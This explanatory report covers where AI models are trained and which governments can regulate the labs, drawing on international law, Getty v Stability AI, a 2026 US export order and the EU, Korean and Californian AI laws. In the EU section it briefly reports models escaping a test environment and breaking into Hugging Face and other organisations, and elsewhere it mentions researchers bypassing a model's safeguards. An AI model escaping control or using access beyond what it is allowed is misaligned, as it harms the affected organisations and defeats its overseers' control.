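# Foreign computing power and national authority over AI developers

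## Where AI is trained, and which governments can claim authority over it

Developers of advanced artificial intelligence, usually called labs, train their models on thousands of specialised chips working together in large data centres. The computing power of these chips is called compute. Many leading labs own little compute and rent it instead, and the data centre may be in another country or belong to a foreign company. A government that wants to supervise such a lab may find that the lab's offices are in its own capital, but the machines are in another country and the company that runs them answers to a third government.

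Writers on AI policy disagree about whether training a model abroad weakens the authority of the lab's own government. Some think authority lies with the country where the machines are. Others think it lies with the home country of the lab, of its customers, or of the company that runs the data centre. No public authority in an allied country (one with a security alliance or close partnership with the other countries involved) appears to have published a general assessment. Anyone who wants the regulators' view has to assemble it from court rulings, merger decisions, statutes and bills, most of which are about other subjects.

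### What training takes, and why labs rent

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can regulate AI through compute because of the properties of the chips that supply it. Making an AI model takes compute, data, algorithms and people who can combine them. Unlike data, algorithms and finished models, chips are hard to copy. Their owner can deny a customer access, and a cluster of thousands uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide.

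Training an AI model means running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, a little at a time until its output improves. Engineers measure this work in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold that *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares with its counterparts elsewhere. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If a run achieves 40 per cent of that rate in practice, 10,000 chips would reach the EU's threshold in about 29 days.

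The largest runs need far more, but 10,000 chips is still a small share of the world total, which The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s in January 2026. So a country with a negligible share of the world's compute can still host a training run that EU law treats as serious. A run usually has one host country because developers tend to keep its chips close together. The chips exchange results constantly, and communicating over distance reduces efficiency.

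After training, a model can use more compute to sample many answers or reason for longer before it replies, which can let it do things it otherwise could not. Ansari points out that the existing thresholds do not account for this. The lab can run this later computation in a different data centre, under a different government.

The best public estimates of who holds AI chips come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. Its *AI Chip Owners* describes OpenAI as renting mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Labs inside larger companies, such as Google DeepMind, presumably use mostly their parents' chips. Renting makes commercial sense for an independent lab because its needs jump from one month to the next, data centres are slow and expensive to build, and a cloud company can spread the cost over many customers.

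A data centre's owner, operator and user can be the same company, but often they are different ones. The owner holds title to the building or the chips. The operator runs the site or rents out its computing power. The user, here the lab, sends programs and data over a network and may never visit. Epoch AI mentions data centres that tech companies own jointly with developers or outside investors, and notes that Microsoft rents some compute from smaller cloud companies and then rents it on to its own customers. Each additional company may come from a different country, whose government could also claim authority over the training.

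### Making rules and enforcing them

Lawyers distinguish a state's power to make rules from its power to enforce them, and different legal rules govern each. Prescriptive jurisdiction is a state's legal authority to apply its law to a person, property or conduct. Enforcement jurisdiction is its authority and practical ability to compel obedience through inspections, seizures, orders or fines. The distinction matters here because a state can apply its law to a company's activity abroad but usually can't send inspectors there.

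The standard reference on both is the Restatement (Fourth) of the Foreign Relations Law of the United States, a 2018 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and professors. Although the Restatement is not a treaty, Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, expects it to be influential abroad, but he faults its drafters for relying too heavily on US law.

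Under the Restatement, a state may regulate a matter if it has a "genuine connection" to it. Policy writers call such a link a jurisdictional hook. Criddle (2024), in *Extraterritoriality's Empire*, lists the recognised ones, of which these bear most directly on AI training:

- Territory: a state may regulate people, property and conduct within its borders.
- Nationality: it may regulate what its nationals do abroad, and companies count as nationals.
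- Effects: it may regulate conduct abroad that has a substantial effect at home. The classic case is a foreign cartel that raises prices for domestic buyers.

A state can also claim authority over conduct abroad that harms its nationals or threatens its security, and a government worried about dangerous models might well rely on the security ground.

It is unsettled how weak a territorial link can be and still give a country authority. Ryngaert doubts, for example, that a payment between foreigners has a genuine territorial connection to the United States merely because it is in dollars and clears through a bank account there. Weeks of computation on machines located in a country seems a much stronger link.

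A legal basis for jurisdiction only permits a state to regulate. The state still needs a statute that uses that permission, and American courts, for example, read federal statutes as applying only within the United States unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise.

Section 432 of the Restatement, reprinted with its commentary in an appendix filed in the Second Circuit's *Petersen Energia Inversora, S.A.U. v. Argentine Republic* (2025), sets a different rule for enforcement. A state may enforce law on its own territory, but on another state's territory only with that state's consent. The principle goes back at least to the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form" on another's territory unless some rule permits it. The commentary counts searches, seizures and even administrative investigations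 as enforcement. A state can consent by treaty or case by case, as Indonesia did when it let foreign police in to investigate after the Bali bombings of 2002.

Parliament could lawfully require every British lab to test its models during training, wherever the training happens, but British inspectors would have no right to enter a data centre in Norway to check compliance or enforce the rule.

The same commentary notes, however, that a court or authority may order someone within its jurisdiction to produce documents held abroad. Other states may object, but international law does not forbid the order as long as nobody tries to enforce it on foreign soil. A regulator can therefore demand a lab's training records at the lab's head office and fine the lab if they don't arrive, but it can't go and inspect machines that are abroad.

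### A London lab in a Norwegian data centre

Suppose a lab has its headquarters and staff in London, trains a model in a Norwegian data centre run by a US company, and sells the model in the EU. The UK, Norway, the US and the EU would then each have grounds to claim authority. Norway counts separately from the EU because it is not a member, although it takes part in the single market. The EU is not a state, but it acts like one for this purpose.

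| Government | Role | Hook | What it can do at home, given a suitable statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Home state: the lab's own country | Nationality of the lab; territory, for work done in London | Search the lab's offices, demand records, fine the lab, forbid a release |
| Norway | Host state: where the data centre stands | Territory | Inspect the site, seize chips, stop the run |
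| United States | Operator's state: where the operator has its headquarters | Nationality of the operator | Order the operator to keep records, hand them over or drop the customer |
| European Union | Market state: where customers use the model | Territory, for sales; effects, for the model's impact | Fine the lab, keep the model off the market |

The four governments' claims apply to different things and matter at different times. Norway's is strongest while the chips are running. Once training ends, the lab can copy the weights to London over the network and delete them from the rented machines, leaving no model in Norway. The American claim applies to the operator, so the United States has to act on the lab through its supplier. That claim may be weaker if the operator runs the site through a Norwegian subsidiary, since the subsidiary is a Norwegian company and the United States would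 have to work through its parent. The EU has little basis for a claim until the lab has customers there. Only the British claim lasts from the start of development until the lab stops serving customers, but it gives Britain no authority over the machines.

The EU's claim is the most contested in principle. Criddle argues that a state violates other peoples' right to self-determination when it imposes laws on foreigners abroad who never accepted them. His examples include EU rules on how Silicon Valley companies deploy AI. He does not object to a state regulating its own nationals abroad, provided they keep their political rights at home, so the British claim seems consistent with his view. He holds a minority position, as he more or less concedes. Few international lawyers doubt that states have broad authority to legislate beyond their borders.

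International law does not clearly rank the four governments' claims. The previous Restatement, of 1987, treated customary international law as barring a state from regulating where doing so would be unreasonable, which was judged by weighing its interests against those of other states. The 2018 drafters dropped this rule after finding that states do not behave as if it bound them. Ryngaert agrees with them about custom, but he thinks general principles such as non-intervention and proportionality still oblige states to show restraint. Either way, the lab may have to obey all four governments at once. But Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, stress that a legal claim over a data centre does not amount to control of it, which depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments.

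If the lab moved its seat and staff to Canada but changed nothing else, including where it trains the model, the UK would lose nearly all its authority over the lab. The UK could still regulate any British citizens on the staff, and it would regain some authority if the model had substantial effects in Britain, but the company itself would no longer be based there. The UK would lose far more authority through this move than it did when the compute moved. Arguments about foreign compute sometimes conflate the two kinds of move.

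Or suppose the lab is foreign from the start, a company from a country outside the alliance that rents the Norwegian chips by remote access. This is realistic, since Epoch AI notes that Chinese companies can obtain cloud compute outside China. Britain has no basis for claiming authority unless the model has effects there. Norway and the United States are the only allied governments with such a basis during training, and neither has the lab's staff or offices within reach. They can cut off the lab's access to the chips, but it is harder for them to find out what it was training and why. The operator's nationality also matters. Richardson and colleagues name Norway as one of only five countries in their data with both US and Chinese operators, and if the lab had rented from a Chinese operator, China would have the claim to authority that the United States has in the original case.

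In the last variation, the London lab moves its training to a data centre in Wales, but the operator is still American. The UK gains the right to send inspectors and seize equipment. The United States keeps its claim to authority, because that claim rests on the operator's nationality. Both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Richardson and colleagues conclude from a survey of 775 data centre projects that building at home does not guarantee a country control if foreign companies run the site.

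### Three levels of compute sovereignty

Governments that worry about this often speak of "compute sovereignty". *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) divides it into three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the chipmakers. In the invented case, Norway has sovereignty at the territorial level. It lacks it at the ownership level if the US company owns the site as well as running it, and at the chip level if the chips are Nvidia's. Britain has no sovereignty at any level before the move to Wales, and has it only at the territorial level afterwards.

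The scheme fits the legal principles imperfectly. The territorial level matches the territorial principle fairly well. The ownership level roughly matches the nationality principle, but Hawkins and his co-authors count owners, while Richardson and colleagues count operators. When compute is jointly owned or re-rented, the two approaches can assign it to different countries. The chip level has no matching legal principle. A chip maker's government has its strongest claim to authority at the point of sale, when it can license or refuse the export, and a much weaker claim over what a customer later computes on the chips.

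Most countries cannot claim authority even at the territorial level. The three researchers studied nine large cloud providers with roughly 70 per cent of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 225 cloud regions (clusters of large connected data centres), of which 132 had AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries, only 24 of which had the infrastructure to train models.

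The United States dominates in hosting, owning and designing AI chips. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated from customs records that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States, about 10 per cent in China and some 18 per cent elsewhere. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The 72 and 71 per cent figures are close by coincidence, because they describe different sets of chips. American cloud companies commonly build abroad, so some of their compute is in allied countries, and other firms own some of the chips in the United States. Among the five chip designers in Epoch AI's ownership data, only Huawei is not American.

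Germany, Japan and France, allies that once led in supercomputing, now play marginal roles in AI clusters, according to Epoch AI. National shares could still shift quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips doubles about every nine months, so where the next few years' chips go will matter more than where existing ones are.

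## The view that foreign compute takes AI development out of a regulator's reach

On one view, a lab that trains its models on foreign machines has moved the work out of its own regulator's reach. Copyright lawyers have made the first part of the argument and writers on European technology policy the last part, and the strongest version requires both. The example here is again the London lab that trains in a Norwegian data centre run by a US company.

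1. British law may not cover the training at all. Many statutes apply only to what people do inside the country, and the computation takes place in Norway.
2. If British law does cover it, British inspectors still can't enter the data centre without Norway's consent, so they have to rely largely on what the lab tells them.
3. The operator could tell them more, and it could stop the run within minutes. But it answers first to Norway, where its site is, and to the United States, where its headquarters are. If either government told it not to help the British, it would probably obey.
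4. The lab can't work without the machines. A British fine costs it money, whereas losing its chips could end the project. If London and Washington want different things, the lab has good reason to side with whichever can cut off its compute.

Parliament could pass a statute that covers training abroad, but that would not get inspectors into a foreign data centre or make the lab less dependent on its supplier. The point about dependence is a prediction about whom the lab will obey, and it could come true even if lawyers agreed that the UK had full authority.

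A copyright case in London has tested whether UK law covers AI training done abroad. In June 2026, the US government cut off foreigners' access to two American models, which is the closest thing so far to a test of dependence on another country.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued the London company Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions. Getty alleged that Stability had copied millions of pictures from its websites without consent and trained the model on them. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, Stability admitted that it had trained the model on at least some of Getty's images. The two sides disagreed about where the training took place.

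In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the High Court of England and Wales traced Stable Diffusion to research at universities in Munich and Heidelberg. Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, made an agreement with one of the researchers, Robin Rombach, under which Stability gave Rombach and a colleague access over the internet to a computing cluster supplied by Amazon. The law firm William Fry notes that the cluster was outside the UK. According to Travers Smith, Getty said after the judgment that the training took place in the United States. So an English company had provided American machines to researchers from German universities, an arrangement similar to the invented one in Norway.

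Stability is a British company, but that did not help Getty. British copyright law forbids copying in the UK, a rule the law firm Sidley summarizes as "no UK act, no UK infringement." A British company that copies a photograph in the United States has therefore not broken that law.

Getty therefore needed proof that some of the copying had happened in Britain, for instance that someone had downloaded its images onto hardware there during training. Stability asked the court to dismiss the claim before trial, but the judge refused because she thought it had a real prospect of success. Reed Smith note that Getty tried to connect the training with activity in the UK in only one paragraph of its pleadings. Getty took the claim to trial in June 2025 and dropped it on the first day of closing submissions, acknowledging that it had no evidence of training or development in the UK. It also dropped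 two related claims. One concerned infringing images that the model had produced, and Stability had by then blocked the prompts used to generate them. The other concerned database rights and could not succeed without the other claims.

The court never ruled on the training claim. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith formally dismissed it in a second High Court judgment, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025). But she had the order state that Getty had pursued the claim until closing submissions and then abandoned it, so that nobody could later suggest she had decided the point. It therefore remains unclear how much activity in Britain would have been enough, and whether engineers in London who direct a training run on American machines are doing something in the UK that copyright law forbids.

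Getty still had an argument that did not depend on where the training took place. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 also forbids businesses to import or deal in infringing copies. Under section 27(3), an imported article can count as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright, wherever it was actually made. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such an article because creating its weights in Britain would have been an infringement.

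The High Court rejected the argument on 4 November 2025. According to Simkins, in *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI* (2025), the court accepted that an "article" can be intangible, so a model can be one. It also accepted that exposure to Getty's pictures had altered the weights. But the weights had never stored the pictures, only patterns learned from them, so the model was not an infringing copy. On that reasoning, Getty would have lost this claim wherever the servers were.

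Getty did win a limited victory on trade marks. Early versions of Stable Diffusion had generated images bearing the watermark of iStock, a Getty brand, and the judge found enough activity in the UK for British trade mark law to apply. She later refused Stability permission to appeal against that finding.

She did give Getty permission to appeal on the imported-article argument, which she called novel and important, and she thought reasonable lawyers might disagree about it. The Court of Appeal was to hear the case in the week of 9 November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, and no judgment appears to have followed by early December. If Getty wins, a developer that trains abroad could infringe British copyright by bringing the finished model into the country. The appeal does not include the abandoned training claim.

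The case partly supports the view that foreign compute puts training out of reach. A London company was sued in London, but the court did not apply British copyright law to the training because nobody could show that any of it had happened in Britain. New Law Journal's *AI copyright clash* reports the lesson that training abroad may avoid liability if models don't store copies, and A&O Shearman think the issue matters to any company deciding where to develop its models.

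But the limit that stopped Getty comes from copyright law, which is unusually territorial. Under international treaties, each country protects works within its own borders, so a single photograph has a separate copyright in Britain, in the United States and nearly everywhere else. A statute on AI safety need not be limited in this way. The Bribery Act 2010, for example, covers bribes that British companies pay in other countries. Even copyright rules can take account of foreign training, and the EU's rules do this by placing duties on companies that sell models in Europe. Getty had no British statute that covered training abroad, but Parliament could pass one.

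The trial is also mildly encouraging for regulators who cannot inspect machines abroad. Getty's lawyers attributed the decision to drop the training claim to the "impact of oral evidence", so witnesses in London settled where the machines were without anyone visiting them. Regulators can also demand testimony and records at home. However, Stability wanted the court to know that the training had happened abroad, and a lab with something to hide about a training run would be much less helpful. After the case, Getty asked governments, including Britain's, for stronger transparency rules.

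Getty did not sue Amazon, so the case offers no evidence about what an operator would do if its own government and a foreign court gave it conflicting orders.

### The US order of June 2026

Anthropic, an American lab, released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

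Three days later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived on 12 June and applied even to the company's own foreign employees. It could cover foreigners in California because US export law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, note that the United States had never before applied such controls to an AI model, only to the chips that train one.

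The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Amazon is also one of Anthropic's main suppliers of compute, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the cloud contract played any part. Anthropic complied at once, but objected that less capable models could find the same flaws and that one narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process.

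Anthropic disabled the models for all its customers, including Americans, according to its statement of 12 June. The order applied only to foreigners, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) also reported that all customers lost access. Stanciuc (2026) gives a different account in *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*, writing that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone outside the United States.

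The Commerce Department eased the controls in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", in the words of its letter, as reported by Fortune (2026). On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the controls, it lifted them on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The department acted after Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. In its own post, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, prompt warning of serious bypasses and significant compute for government research. Some of this continued work that the company and the government had been doing for nearly two years.

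The episode is weak evidence about compute. The order concerned access to finished models, and Anthropic had to obey it because Anthropic is an American company. The order would have applied even if Anthropic had trained Fable 5 in Norway on its own chips. Anthropic's main cloud suppliers are also American, so the same government had a claim over both the lab and its suppliers. The case therefore doesn't show how a lab would behave if different governments had those claims.

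Still, the episode makes the prediction about dependence easier to believe. The order took effect within hours and made no exception for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, yet on a plain reading the order shut out its British staff along with all other foreigners. If Washington just as abruptly ordered the US operator of the Norwegian data centre to drop foreign customers, a lab whose only copies of its weights were there might lose the model. A lab with recent copies in London would lose time finding other machines. The operator might also cut off more customers than it had to, as Anthropic did, if it couldn't quickly tell which ones were foreign.

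The US government already restricts exports of AI chips, so such an order would not be a large step, although renting out a chip is legally different from exporting one. The order would also give Washington bargaining power. Anthropic changed its safeguards and made its promises while its best models were offline. A British lab in the same position might make promises to the US government about how it tests its models, without the British regulator taking part in the negotiation.

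Graylin and Rosenwasser think the controls will push other countries away from American AI. They point out that the Chinese lab Z.ai released a new model, GLM-5.2, the next day, and advertised that any company could download it and run it on its own hardware. Z.ai must have been preparing the model long before, so the order could have influenced only the timing and the advertising. Still, GLM-5.2 is a real alternative, and it shows why dependence on a model is easier to escape than dependence on compute. A customer that loses access to Fable 5 can download another model, though probably a somewhat worse one, while a lab that loses its data centre has to replace physical hardware.

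### Austria's proposal to move the lab

While the order was still in force, the Austrian government proposed bringing the lab itself to Europe. Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the European Commissioner responsible for technology, asking her to explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union" and offering legal certainty, market access and capital. A Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026), says he did not explain how this could happen and admitted that people would doubt it was possible. He wrote that Europeans would otherwise remain "mere administrators of decisions made elsewhere". Anthropic did not immediately reply to Reuters. Two days after the report, the United States lifted the controls.

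Pröll's phrase could mean several things. A European subsidiary or shareholding would give the EU a firmer legal claim, but Anthropic would still be an American company and have to obey an order like the one of 12 June. Washington would lose most of its authority over Anthropic only if the company moved its headquarters and most of its staff. Anthropic could hardly have taken Fable 5 and Mythos 5 along while the order was in force, because giving them to European employees would have breached it.

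In *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* (2026), Toma, a business consultant, argues that Anthropic would not escape the US government's reach even if it moved to Europe with its models, because "moving a company does not necessarily move its dependencies." He accepts that Europe's stable laws might attract a lab after what happened in June. But the lab would still need advanced chips, large cloud providers and a great deal of electricity, and American firms control most of the chips and clouds. He puts the American share of Europe's cloud market at around 70 per cent. He argues that a government can influence a lab by controlling just one critical link in this chain.

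The argument is good, and competition between cloud companies does little to weaken it. A lab unhappy with Amazon can switch to Google, Microsoft or Oracle, but all four companies are under the authority of the US government.

Dependence on chips is less immediate than dependence on clouds, however. An American cloud company can end a customer's access overnight if the US government orders it to. A chip that a European firm has already bought and installed will normally keep working, so a ban on new sales would hurt a lab more slowly, as its rivals moved to better hardware. That would not take very long at the current rate of growth in computing power. Even so, a lab that owns its chips or uses a European operator would have time to finish a training run and look for alternatives, while a lab on an American cloud might not.

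How much this matters depends on the size of the model. A training run that just reaches the EU's threshold for systemic risk needs so few chips that a lab could plausibly get them from a European operator. A lab trying to keep up with Anthropic needs far more, and for now would probably have to use American cloud providers. The European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act aims to increase Europe's own supply.

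Toma's argument also shows more about influence than about regulation. A government that can cut off a lab's compute can make threats, but this does not give it knowledge of what the lab is training or any right to enter its offices. The threat does not stop a European regulator from doing its work either. If the regulator told the lab to test a model before release and Washington did not object, the lab would have good reason to comply.

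The lab would be in a difficult position if the two governments' orders conflicted. EU law might require it to show a model to European testers while a US order to its cloud supplier made that impossible. The lab would then have to break EU law or lose its computing power, and it would probably break the law and pay the fine. Nobody knows how often allied governments would let a dispute reach that point. The events of June 2026 tell us little about this, because the EU could not enforce its rules on the most capable models until 2 August, more than a month after the US had withdrawn its order.

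## The view that authority follows the lab and its customers

Others think the location of the machines matters little. A government can put duties on the company that develops a model, or on any company that offers one to people in its territory, and those duties apply wherever the model was trained. Governments have long regulated other goods this way. The EU refuses meat from foreign slaughterhouses that don't meet its hygiene standards, so exporters who want European customers meet them.

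Several recent AI laws follow this approach. The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer models in the EU, South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to conduct that affects people in Korea, and California's SB 53 applies to companies that train very large models. The duties in these laws don't depend on where the chips are. It is less clear whether a government can make a distant lab obey, and whether a law about selling models covers a model that the lab doesn't release.

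### How the EU AI Act applies to labs abroad

The Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on "providers", the companies that develop the models and offer them under their own names. Article 2, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, covers providers who place such models on the EU market "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". A provider places a model on the market by making it available there for the first time. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it can do this through downloads, cloud services, apps with the model built in, or an API, which lets other software use the model.

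The London lab with the Norwegian data centre therefore becomes a provider when it first offers its model to EU customers. Article 2 does not mention where a model is trained, so moving the training run to Wales or Virginia would not change the lab's duties.

The size of the training run affects the provider's duties. A model that took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video normally counts as general-purpose. Its provider must document how it trained the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold for systemic risk, the provider must also test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

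A lab must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ FLOP or of learning that it will. Labs reserve their compute well in advance, so they usually know before training ends that they will pass the threshold. The EU can therefore learn of a training run while the chips in Norway are still working, although it relies largely on the lab's own figures. The lab may argue that its model is less capable than the threshold implies, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones.

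One duty that does concern the machines requires providers of systemic-risk models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse. The London lab would have to satisfy the EU that its model was secure in the Norwegian data centre, but EU officials would still need Norway's consent to inspect the building.

A lab based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before offering a model there. Under Article 54 of the Act, the representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models. A representative with reason to think that the lab is breaking the law must resign and tell the Office why. The EU can therefore order someone on its own territory to produce documents. Free open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless they pose systemic risk.

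### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office could not compel labs to do anything until 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out its new powers article by article:

- Article 91: it can require documents and information from the provider.
- Article 92: if these are not enough, or if independent scientists warn of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including the source code.
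- Article 93: it can require the provider to comply, to reduce a risk or, in the worst case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Article 101: the Commission can fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The percentage is the higher figure for any company with turnover above €500 million. Christoph calculates that Alphabet, Google's parent, could face a fine of more than €9 billion. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that providers of models placed on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

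Officials can use all these powers from Brussels. They can query a model through an API wherever its servers are, and read documents without inspecting the chips. The Act gives them no power to enter a lab's data centre, even one in the EU.

A fine would be harder to collect from a lab with no money or property in Europe, because courts rarely enforce another country's penalties. But the lab would presumably have European customers, since the Act would not otherwise apply to it, and the Commission could threaten to cut it off from them.

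### How the Commission has used its powers so far

Before August, the European Commission said "technical compliance dialogues" were its first tool of choice, and that it might use its formal powers if talks were not sufficient. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after those powers took effect, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents non-EU labs under the Act, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

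Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, drawing on an interview with Commissioner Virkkunen, reports that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request, and the company then risks a fine for ignoring it.

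The Commission soon faced a harder case. In July, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. At a press briefing on 11 September, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was time for such companies to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over particular incidents before.

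*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing Euronews, that both labs gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but that the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 9 October the Commission also convened its Scientific Panel, the independent experts who advise the AI Office, for a special meeting on models that had escaped their developers' control. No fine, compulsory evaluation or market restriction appears to have followed by early December.

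These requests are the best practical evidence for the view that authority follows customers. Both labs and their main compute suppliers are American, but the Commission still questioned the labs. The evidence is limited because the labs' answers are not public and both labs were cooperating before they had to. The Commission has also not yet ordered a lab to do something burdensome against its wishes.

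### South Korea and California

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 4 extends it to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a domestic representative if its revenue or number of Korean users exceeds a set level. The developer of a system trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and monitor it for safety incidents. The London lab could therefore have duties under Korean law for a model it trained in Norway.

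The Korean penalties are tiny compared with the EU's. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large lab would probably comply to protect its business and reputation in Korea rather than to avoid the fine.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, instead covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. The fullest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

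| Law | What triggers the duties | Compute threshold for the main safety duties | Local representative | Does the location of compute matter? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing a model on the EU market | 10²⁵ FLOP | Required of non-EU labs | No | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Korean AI Basic Act | Effects on the Korean market or users | 10²⁶ FLOP | Required above set levels of revenue or users | No | 30 million won |
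| California's SB 53 | Training, or starting to train, a frontier model | 10²⁶ operations, plus $500 million in revenue for the fullest duties | Not required | No | $1 million per violation |

The Korean and Californian thresholds are ten times the European one, so the 10,000 chips that would reach the European threshold in 29 days would need more than nine months to reach the higher ones.

SB 53 does not specify how far it applies outside California. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so they are under the state's jurisdiction wherever they train. The omission would matter mainly for the London lab, because a court would probably look for some link to California, such as an office or customers there, before it let the state fine a British company for a training run in Norway.

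### Copyright rules for models trained elsewhere

Training abroad has caused more trouble for copyright law than for safety law. *Location Is All You Need* (Rättzén, 2024) describes a loophole in which a developer copies protected works in a country that allows it, finishes the model there, and then sells the model in countries where the copying would have been illegal. Stability AI used the location of its training as a defence when Getty sued it in London.

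Rättzén credits the EU with the first attempt to close the loophole. EU law lets companies copy works for text and data mining unless the copyright owner has reserved that use. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect these reservations. According to Recital 106, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the duty applies wherever the copying took place. So a lab that trains a model in Virginia and wants to offer it in France is supposed to leave out articles from any French newspaper that has opted out of data mining.

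Under the rule, Getty would not have had to prove where the training happened, but it might still not have won any money. The rule creates a duty that the AI Office enforces with fines, and does not make copying in Virginia an infringement of European copyright. Enforcement has begun with companies that published no summary of their training data or did not answer informal questions about copyright.

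Rättzén worries that if other countries copy the EU, as many did with its data protection law, a single training run would fall under several conflicting copyright laws. Brazil has already indicated that it might follow the EU. He proposes a treaty modelled on patent law, where a similar problem has long existed with goods made abroad by a patented process. Countries agreed on how far their patents apply when such goods are imported, and he thinks they could do the same for models.

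The UK's Intellectual Property Office has consulted on the question. Noam Shemtov, a law professor at Queen Mary University of London, thinks Britain should not follow the EU. Shemtov (2026) argues in *Against Extraterritorial Reach* that a British rule for overseas training would fit badly with international law and the territorial nature of copyright. He also doubts that the European rule has a firm legal basis or will achieve its aims. He expects a similar rule in Britain to discourage investment and limit access to advanced AI there.

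He has a point about the legal basis, because the binding article requires only a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which is itself mostly territorial. The statement about training abroad appears in a recital, and recitals help courts interpret a law but can't create duties on their own. A lab could argue that EU copyright law doesn't apply to copies made in Virginia, so its policy need not cover them. Nobody knows whether the EU's Court of Justice would agree.

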